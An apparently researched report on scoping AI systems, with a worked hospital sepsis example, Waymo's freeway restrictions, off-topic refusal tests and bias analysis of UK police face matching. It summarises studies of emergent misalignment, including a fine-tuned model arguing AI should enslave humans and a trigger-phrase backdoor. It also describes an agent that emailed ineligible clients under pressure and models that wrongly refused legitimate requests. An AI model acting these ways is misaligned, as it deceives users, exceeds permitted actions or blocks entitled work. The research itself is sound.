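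The maker's intended purpose or indications set the outer limit for the task and population, and the hospital's own statement of scope should normally be narrower. The operational design domain is a better model for the setting and input quality, because these can change from hour to hour and need checking at every use.

### Checks before a score reaches staff

Enforcement at the invented hospital would have three steps, each of which withholds some scores and passes those patients to a person.

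The software first checks its inputs. It compares the patient's age, ward and treatment codes with the statement, then looks for missing, old or impossible values, such as a temperature of 98 in a Celsius field, which is probably a Fahrenheit reading. These checks are easy to run, and if the software refuses a case, a nurse can often reverse the refusal by taking the missing measurement.

Next comes a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which measures how far a patient lies from the patients in the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way inputs move together. For two inputs its square is

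D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the patient's pulse and temperature in standard deviations from the average, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose ρ is 0.6, because patients with a fever tend to have a fast pulse. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 5. A patient whose pulse is two above and whose temperature is two below has a D² of 20. If the inputs are roughly normally distributed, 5% of training patients exceed 5.99. With the limit set there, the first patient gets a score and the second does not.

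A fast pulse with a low temperature can be a sign of severe sepsis. An unusual patient may be the one who most needs attention, so withholding the score is safe only if someone sees the patient promptly. Because the detector uses only the inputs, it also cannot detect concept drift, where patients with familiar inputs start to have different outcomes.

The third step is abstention, in which the system has a usable score but leaves the decision to a person because the score is too uncertain. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and it amounts to choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a needless sepsis alert counts as a loss of 1, a missed case as 9, and a nurse's review as 0.6, including the loss from the nurse's own mistakes. If the probability of sepsis is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for an alert, 9p for no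 alert, and 0.6 for a review. Review is the best option when p is between 6.7% (0.6/9) and 40% (1 − 0.6). The rule depends on good calibration. If the system reports 50% for patients whose true risk is 30%, it will send alerts where a review would have been better.

The next table shows the results of applying all three steps to the same 1,000 patients, who all meet the basic age and ward conditions. The first two steps together are assumed to stop a tenth of the patients at each score.

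| Step | Scores withheld | Of these, patients with sepsis | Patients still in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | 53 | 5 | 947 |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | 47 | 5 | 900 |
| Abstention between 6.7% and 40% | 180 | 32 | 720 |
| Total | 280 | 42 | 720 |

The system classifies 662 of the remaining 720 patients correctly, or 92%. Without any checks, at a threshold of 30%, it classified 77% of patients correctly. Much of the improvement comes from removing the hardest patients from the count. More than a quarter of all patients, including 42 of the 100 with sepsis, now depend on staff. If nobody reviews them, the hospital catches only 45 of the 100 sepsis cases.

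Adding up the costs gives a fairer comparison. With no checks and a threshold of 30%, the 214 needless alerts and 14 missed cases total 340 units. Abstention alone lowers the total to 296. Adding the first two steps, input checks and detectors, raises it to 330, because in this example the patients they stop are no harder to score than anyone else. Scoring those 100 patients with abstention would have cost 26 units, while reviewing them all costs 60. Input checks and detectors are therefore worth having only if the system makes considerably more mistakes on the patients they stop. A hospital can test this by having the system score those patients without showing staff the results, then comparing the scores with the patients' outcomes.

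The hospital also needs enough staff to review the cases on which the system abstains. If its nurses can review only 150 of every 1,000 patients, it must narrow the abstention band and accept more errors by the system. It should also count refusals separately for each group of patients, because a detector will tend to refuse patients from groups that were rare in the training data.

### Waymo inside and outside its limits

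In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the scope, or operational design domain, of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. According to Waymo (2026), on 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger domain that added parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento. Until then, CBS News reported, the company could drive in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, then had to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo applied in January, and the CPUC (2026) approved the plan on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

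Waymo's safety record within its limits is strong. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026: 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo says the second figure represents 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

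These comparisons show that the cars, within their limits, crash less than people do, but working out how much of the difference comes from the limits would require a comparison with the same cars in a wider domain. The averages also cover many versions of the system. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so conclusions from older miles may not hold for today's cars. And the data come mostly from one kind of driving. Quartz (2026) reported that in an earlier release, covering 220 million miles through March, the cars had travelled only on pre-mapped urban roads.

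Waymo added freeways later, and began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo made corrections, paused freeway rides nationwide and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesman who gave the reason as "recurring incursions" into zones where construction crews were at work. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

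The restricted domain did not prevent any of this, because it included Route 101. A map can exclude a one-night closure only if someone updates it in time, so the cars had to notice for themselves that the road was closed. They either did not recognise the closure or recognised it and drove on, and both are failures to enforce the domain's limits. Waymo had relied on May's corrections when it widened the cars' use again, but those corrections had not solved the problem.

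A written domain did make the response more precise. The DMV could withdraw permission for freeways but keep it for city streets, where Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week. The company then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else it offered them. In total, freeway trips stopped in five of Waymo's 13 areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). If the permit had covered "driving in California", officials would have had less precise options.

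In California, emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars at short notice during an incident, under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. A hospital could similarly suspend its alert on one ward while the ward changes its monitors. In both cases, the limit works only if somebody sends the message and the system acts on it.

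### Instructing a general-purpose model to do one job

A general-purpose model is not built for one domain, but an organisation can assign it one with instructions that describe the job and tell it to decline everything else. Relins and Birks would still class the result as general-purpose. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such instructions work for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments, running each on 20 openly available models and six commercial ones.

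Each assistant received questions it should answer and 3,351 exam questions unrelated to its job. In a harder version, another language model rewrote the exam questions to look relevant to the job while keeping the same answers. These are some of the results in English.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
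| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the differences between them are still instructive. Nearly all of them accepted the questions they should have, so a short trial with ordinary users would have shown little difference between them. They differed enormously on disguised requests, and a cheaper model could be far worse than the expensive one from the same company.

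Lei and colleagues seem to go too far when they regard an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question as having lost control. A bank suffers little if its assistant answers a question about physics, and a model might be laxer about harmless requests than about risky ones. But the disguised questions do matter to an appointment scheduler, because patients will mix questions about doses and symptoms with questions about times, and so make out-of-scope requests look like in-scope ones without any malice.

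A model that refuses off-topic requests may also refuse legitimate ones. Given 950 legitimate requests and 50 plain off-topic ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro would, at the rates in the table, refuse all 50 off-topic requests and about 50 legitimate ones, so half of its refusals would be mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 would refuse about two legitimate requests and answer about two off-topic ones.

Stricter instructions can help, but they can also make a model refuse legitimate questions. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user's message that told the model to disregard the text above and return to the organisation's instructions. With Llama-3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but acceptance of legitimate ones fell from 96.7% to 56.6%.

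Answering one off-topic question can also make a system more likely to answer others. After a human-resources assistant based on Llama-3.3 answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for undisguised ones dropped from 99.6% to 53.0%. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would not detect this drop.

A question can be on topic but still out of scope if the documents the assistant relies on do not contain the answer. *ELOQ* (2024) tested models on such questions about news articles. Adding two worked examples to the instructions substantially improved every model's accuracy. Instructing the models to reason step by step raised the larger models' accuracy by a further 5 to 10 percentage points but made little difference for smaller ones.

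### Filters and fine-tuning

Organisations can also train a model to decline requests outside its scope, or put a filter in front of it. Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared these methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), using small models that are now old. In one experiment they confined Mistral-7B to either language tasks or mathematical and programming tasks. The table gives results for the language assistant first and the mathematical one second.

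| Method | In-scope requests refused | Out-of-scope requests refused, kinds used in training | Out-of-scope requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10%, 16% | 70%, 33% | 42%, 28% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 1%, 0% | 95%, 99% | 28%, 52% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10%, 16% | 100%, 100% | 79%, 96% |
| Filter on the model's internal state | 19%, 4% | 100%, 100% | 91%, 93% |

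Fine-tuning means further training on examples, in this case correct answers to permitted requests and refusals of others. It almost eliminated wrong refusals, but the model mainly learned to refuse the kinds of request it had been trained to refuse. More varied examples helped a great deal. Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, worked well on new kinds of request but was difficult to tune. The filter was a small separate classifier that used the model's internal state to allow or block an answer. It was the most consistent method on unfamiliar requests, but it blocked 19% of the language assistant's legitimate work.

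The hospital faced the same trade-off with its detector. The remedy is also the same, which is to measure wrong refusals and wrong acceptances separately and to include kinds of request that nobody used in training. Where the job allows it, an organisation can avoid much of the problem by restricting the system's output. If the software accepts only a probability or one of ten fixed replies from the system, a disguised request for a poem produces nothing useful.

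### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model for one job can change how it behaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no malicious or deceptive answers to those questions. In some of its answers, the fine-tuned model argued that AI should enslave humans.

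In a control experiment, the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. The model learned to write the same code without the wider effect, which suggests that the effect depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself. In another version, the fine-tuned model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, so ordinary tests without the phrase would not have detected the misbehavior.

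Later work found the effect with training data closer to a hospital's. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the misalignment.

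No hospital would deliberately train a model on harmful advice, so these experiments do not show how likely problems are in normal use. But old clinic letters can contain bad advice. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened models' refusals of dangerous requests, though less than harmful data did. An organisation that fine-tunes a model for one task therefore needs to test it far outside that task, which weakens the argument that narrowing a system's scope reduces testing.

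### Changes by the vendor and by staff

A model can change while an organisation's instructions stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the later version answered fewer sensitive questions. Those versions are no longer available, but the problem applies to any organisation that rents a model. The differences between models in *OffTopicEval* suggest how much a replacement could matter. Moving an assistant from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the cheaper Flash-Lite, with the instructions unchanged, would have cut refusals of disguised questions from 99% to 37%.

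Contracts can keep the system at one version for a time, and an organisation can rerun its tests of in-scope and out-of-scope requests before it accepts a new one. Neither measure prevents staff from widening the system's use. This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the original scope, through a series of small requests that each seem reasonable or through a changed setting, as when British police altered the threshold of their face-matching system.

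In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated this kind of pressure at an invented Hong Kong asset management firm. An AI agent (a model that can use software tools by itself) had to email quarterly results to existing professional clients who had consented to marketing. Only 14 of the 415 people in the firm's database qualified. A simulated manager then complained six times that the number of recipients was too low, but never told the agent to break a rule. One version of the agent's instructions stated the three conditions for receiving the email, while the other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting.

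The agent contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were written down, and in 13 of 15 when it had the vague description. In the worst run with the vague description, it emailed 220 people. The agent also searched for ineligible people in every run under both sets of instructions, so a firm that checked only the emails would have underestimated how close it had come to a breach. Reading the emails would not have helped much, because each one was accurate and well written, and the problem was who received it.

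Voroshilov then added four controls: a statement of purpose that the agent saw at every turn, a contact search that returned only eligible people, a log, and a check before each email. Limiting what the agent could find worked better than checking each email just before it was sent. With all four controls, the agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs. With only the log and the final check, it tried to send between two and twelve forbidden emails per run. The check blocked them all, but in two runs the agent emailed no one, not even the clients it was supposed to reach.

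This was one task at one simulated firm, mostly with one model, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance. The direction of the result is still plausible. So is the finding that, even with no pressure from the manager, between one and five recipients per run were ineligible because duplicate records gave conflicting information about their consent or investor status. Using a database field to define a system's scope therefore depends on that field being reliable.

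The weak point in the invented hospital's scope is the permitted action. Bed managers might start sorting patients by sepsis score because the number is available and seems informative. A rule against this in a policy document, like Voroshilov's statement of purpose, would probably help. The hospital could also send the alert to the ward nurse and keep the score off the bed managers' screens, which would be the equivalent of the restricted search. If the bed managers have a good reason to want the score, they can ask for a wider scope, and the hospital can test the score for that use first.

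## Measuring bias among the people in scope

A scope statement defines which people a system covers, and a bias test compares the system's errors across groups of those people. Testers should choose the groups, the harm and the measure before they see any results. They then check that the recorded outcomes are right, calculate each group's error rates with a margin of uncertainty, and repeat the calculation at every threshold that staff use.

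### Groups, harms and measures

A single error rate for a broad group can hide large differences within it. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police face matcher, the false match rate for Black subjects at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.5% overall, but 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. False match rates also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

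Testing more groups makes a false finding more likely, because each comparison at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. With twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Choosing the groups in advance limits the number of comparisons and stops testers from reporting only the ones that suit them.

Which errors to count depends on the harm they cause. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed may die, whereas an unnecessary alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, so a hospital should care most about gaps in sensitivity between groups. With the face matcher, a false match can send police to the home of someone unconnected to the photograph they searched with.

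There are several ways to compare false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical hospital tests its sepsis alert on 1,000 patients from each of two groups. Sepsis affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and the alert catches 80% of cases in each group.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Share of the group that the system flags | 160/1,000 = 16% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
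| False positive rate | Share of patients without sepsis whom it flags | 80/900 = 9% | 160/800 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged patients who do not have sepsis | 80/160 = 50% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False positive share | Share of all false positives that fall on the group | 80/240 = 33% | 160/240 = 67% |

The system has the same false discovery rate across groups, but it burdens group B more by the other three measures. The false discovery rate matters to a nurse who wants an alert to mean the same thing for every patient, while a patient without sepsis has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The false positive share describes the total burden on a group, so it also depends on how many patients are in the group.

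Equal flagging rates would be a poor goal here, because group B has twice as much sepsis. But the flagging rate is the only one of the four that testers can calculate without labels, which makes it useful when they do not trust the labels.

### Why the measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict with an equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, meaning that a share p of them have the outcome. If the system's sensitivity, or true positive rate, is TPR, it correctly flags N × p × TPR people. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

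FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV. If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same sensitivity, their false positive rates are proportional to p/(1 − p), so they must differ if the base rates do. In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1/9 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so group B's false positive rate has to be 2.25 times as high as group A's.

Suppose the hospital lowered group B's false positive rate to match group A's without missing more cases. Group B would then have 71 false alarms and 160 correct ones. An alert would be wrong 31% of the time in group B and 50% of the time in group A, so the inequality would have shifted from the false positive rate to the share of alerts that are wrong. In practice, this conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system raises no false alarms.

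This equation helps explain a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Angwin, Larson and colleagues found in *Machine Bias* (2016) that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of White ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the rating meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of Black defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended, as did about 59% of White ones. Both sets of figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White ones, and COMPAS had rated 72% of Black reoffenders as higher-risk, compared with 52% of White ones. With all these rates, the equation gives false positive rates close to those that Angwin and colleagues found.

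Narrowing the population can ease the conflict if it brings the groups' base rates closer together. If Group B has more sepsis only because its patients are older, restricting the alert to patients over 65 would remove much of the difference. If the base rates still differ, the organisation has to decide which inequality does more harm. Small gaps between groups are also of little use if the error rates are high, as they were for GPT-4's clinical predictions.

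### When the label is wrong

The base rates in the COMPAS dispute came from records of new arrests and charges, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Three of the four measures in the table assume the label is correct, so a system can look fair on all three even when the label is biased.

The best-known example is a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. The system had the narrow, well-defined task of predicting how much a patient's care would cost. It did this about equally well for both groups, so a test against recorded costs would have found little wrong with it.

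But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and cost was a poor measure of need. Providers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The system therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

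They also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. When the label was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the system's maker, they found that a label combining health and cost cut the bias by 84%. The problem was the choice of target, and making the target precise had not helped. A narrow system is arguably more exposed to this mistake because everything it does depends on one label.

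The sepsis alert could have a less visible version of the same problem. Suppose 100 patients in each group have sepsis, and the system flags 80 in group A but only 60 in group B. An alert prompts doctors to run tests, so the hospital records all the flagged cases. It also records all 20 unflagged cases in group A, but only 15 of the 40 in group B, where doctors order fewer tests when there is no alert. The measured sensitivity in group B is then 60/75, or 80%, the same as in group A, because the 25 patients whose sepsis nobody recorded count as correct negatives.

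Testers can look for this by asking clinicians to review a random sample of records from each group, including patients without an alert, and to judge, without seeing the scores, who had sepsis. They can also compare the label with a second measure of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared costs with chronic conditions.

### The police face matcher

Label bias was not a problem in the National Physical Laboratory test, because the researchers knew who was in each photograph they searched for. The photographs showed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with police cadets for the under-18s. The volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. The program searched a database of about 180,000 photographs, nearly all of them real custody images, with equal numbers of men and women from each of the three ethnic groups.

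The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in a further 3,914. The researchers repeated the analysis at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
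| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

As the threshold falls, the bias shrinks when measured as the ratio of false match rates but grows when measured as the difference between them. At 0.80, the rate for Black subjects is nearly 140 times the rate for White subjects, and the difference is 5.5 percentage points. At 0.70, the rate is about four times as high, and the difference is 39 points. The difference is the better guide to harm because it corresponds to the number of extra false matches.

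The ratio at 0.80 is also unreliable. The standard error of the White rate was 0.04 points, the same as the rate itself. This happens when only one person in a group has any errors, so the figure probably depends on a single volunteer. The gap itself is not in doubt. The 95% intervals, about two standard errors either side of each estimate, are roughly 3% to 8% for Black subjects and 2% to 6% for Asian subjects. The difference between the Black and Asian rates was not statistically significant.

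False matches usually have the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search photograph, so the burden also depends on who the police search for. The researchers estimated who would come top of the list in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of false matches |
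|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |

If there had been equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the false matches instead of 9%. The laboratory pointed out that the choice of photographs can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. Running fewer searches for a group reduces its share of the false matches, but each search is still just as likely to produce an error.

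The choice of whom to scan can be biased even if the algorithm is perfectly accurate. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, covers a different tool that lets officers photograph someone with a phone and search for a match on the spot. In 2025, 24% of the 271 people whom South Wales officers scanned were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there. The 95% interval around 24% runs from about 19% to 29%, so chance alone would not explain the difference.

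### A higher threshold, reversed within a month

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from police documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

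The two percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. The police probably lost some useful leads, because correct matches tend to score lower when the photograph is a blurred still from a security camera. Even the highest threshold kept 92% of the correct matches in the laboratory's test, but the volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed. The police could have found out by following up a random sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed and recording how many were right for each ethnic group.

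The public heard about the bias in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had learned of it only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office maintained that training and human checks protected the public, but it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the laboratory's results applies.

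### The replacement algorithm and the inspectors' findings

The replacement algorithm is made by Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. Its scores use a different scale, on which every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group.

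Outside that range, some gaps appeared. The fairest comparison with the old algorithm is at settings that produce similar numbers of false matches overall.

| Algorithm and threshold | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| New, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Old, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
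| New, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |

The new algorithm is more accurate and much more even across groups, but it has gaps at very strict settings. With the threshold at 7,727, it found the right person in 97.4% of searches for Asian subjects, 95.2% for White subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects.

Police may not get the same results. They search about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as in the test, and a larger database gives each search more chances of a false match. Poorer photographs would lower the scores of correct matches. Both effects narrow the range of error-free thresholds and could eliminate it. The laboratory also found that range using the same photographs on which it reported perfect accuracy, so testing with new volunteers would be stricter.

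The inspectorate published its findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), again drawing on the Guardian, reports that inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and acted inappropriately. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which the laboratory's test did not cover.

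Bot Mutiny does not name the algorithm that police were using when the inspectors visited, so the finding of bias could concern either the old algorithm or its replacement, which the Home Office expected to come into use during 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. With a rate that high, the stricter threshold of 2024 was probably not back in force for most of that year.

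The human checks that the Home Office relied on have also failed at least once. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Russell Webster's *Facial recognition technology in policing* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary briefing, links retrospective matching to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Police cannot calculate a false discovery rate for any ethnic group unless they record the outcome of each match, and CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectors' findings.

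### How many cases a test needs

Whether a test can detect a gap depends on the number of cases in each group. For two groups of equal size with true error rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects a real gap. For rates of 4.0% and 5.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0520)/0.015², or about 3,150 cases per group.

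| Error rates in the two groups | Cases needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 4% and 8% | 550 |
| 4.0% and 5.5% | 3,150 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases, so small gaps are very expensive to detect.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but in the face-matching test they were not. Each volunteer appeared in about ten searches, and a person whose face resembles someone in the database is likely to produce repeated false matches. For Black subjects, about 1,080 searches gave a standard error of 1.5 points, the same as about 230 independent searches would have given. To distinguish the Asian rate from the Black rate, the laboratory would have needed about 12 times as many volunteers, or more than 1,000 in each group.

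The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 2,010, the replacement algorithm had false match rates of 6.6% for Black subjects and 3.5% for White subjects, but the differences between ethnic groups were not significant. A difference may fail to reach significance only because the test was small, so under this rule a laboratory with fewer volunteers would find more systems equitable. It would be better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass a system only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies below it.

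A system that makes no errors in a test may still have a nonzero error rate. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%.

The replacement algorithm made no false matches in 3,914 searches at its best thresholds, which gives an upper limit on its false match rate of about 0.08%, or one in 1,300 searches. For Black women, who accounted for roughly 590 of the searches, the limit is about 0.5%. If the ten or so searches for each woman were completely dependent, only the 60 women would count as separate trials, and the limit would rise to 5%. The true limit is between 0.5% and 5%.

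### Narrow scopes and small groups

Narrowing the population makes it harder to find enough patients to measure bias. Suppose the invented hospital belongs to a chain, a minority makes up 10% of the patients, and sepsis affects 10% of all patients. The hospital wants to know whether the alert's sensitivity is 10 points lower for the minority (76% instead of 86%) and whether its false positive rate is 10 points higher (34% instead of 24%). The majority has nine times as many patients, so its rates are already fairly precise. The hospital then needs about 155 minority patients with sepsis to test for the difference in sensitivity and about 190 without sepsis to test for the difference in false positive rates.

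| Scope | Patients a year | Minority patients with sepsis | Wait to test sensitivity | Wait to test false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 60,000 | 600 | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| One hospital | 12,000 | 120 | 15 months | 2 months |
| Six wards | 5,000 | 50 | 3 years | 5 months |

The hospital's scope statement allowed the alert on six wards for twelve months. That permission would expire two years before the hospital could detect a serious gap in missed cases. After one year, the hospital might find that the system had flagged 43 of the 50 minority patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 86%. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 93%, so the result is compatible with a large gap or with none. Detecting such a gap for minority women alone would take about six years. Small police operations have the same problem. South Wales officers scanned about 65 people from ethnic minorities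 in 2025, and even no false matches among them would have been compatible with a false match rate of up to 4.6%.

Merging small groups makes the numbers look better but can hide the people most at risk, as the figures for Black men and women did. Another common remedy is to pull each small group's estimate towards the overall average. Like the mix of local and pooled estimates described earlier, this reduces chance error, but it also makes any real gap between groups look smaller.

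A hospital cannot recruit extra sepsis patients from a small group the way a laboratory can recruit volunteers to have their faces photographed, but it can test an alert on more patients than it will use it for. The chain could run the alert in every hospital for three months with the scores hidden from staff, measure sensitivity for each group, and then permit its use only on the six wards. Because the wards' patients and measurements may differ from those of the chain as a whole, the wards would still have to check their own false positive rates, which takes five months. Error rates can also change when staff start to act on a system's output, as Amsterdam found with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The hidden run would at least reveal any large gap between groups in missed cases before any patient depended on the alert.

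## Making the system's outputs explainable

People call an AI system explainable in three senses: a person can read the whole model and work out what it would do with any patient, a tool can give reasons for a single output, or an explanation helps staff notice when an output is wrong. A hospital that relies on nurses to check its sepsis alert needs explanations that help them notice wrong alerts, and neither a readable model nor a list of reasons guarantees that.

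### A model that people can read

The explainable boosting machine is a readable type of model for tables of data, and Amsterdam chose it for its welfare applications. *InterpretML* (2019) gives the general form:

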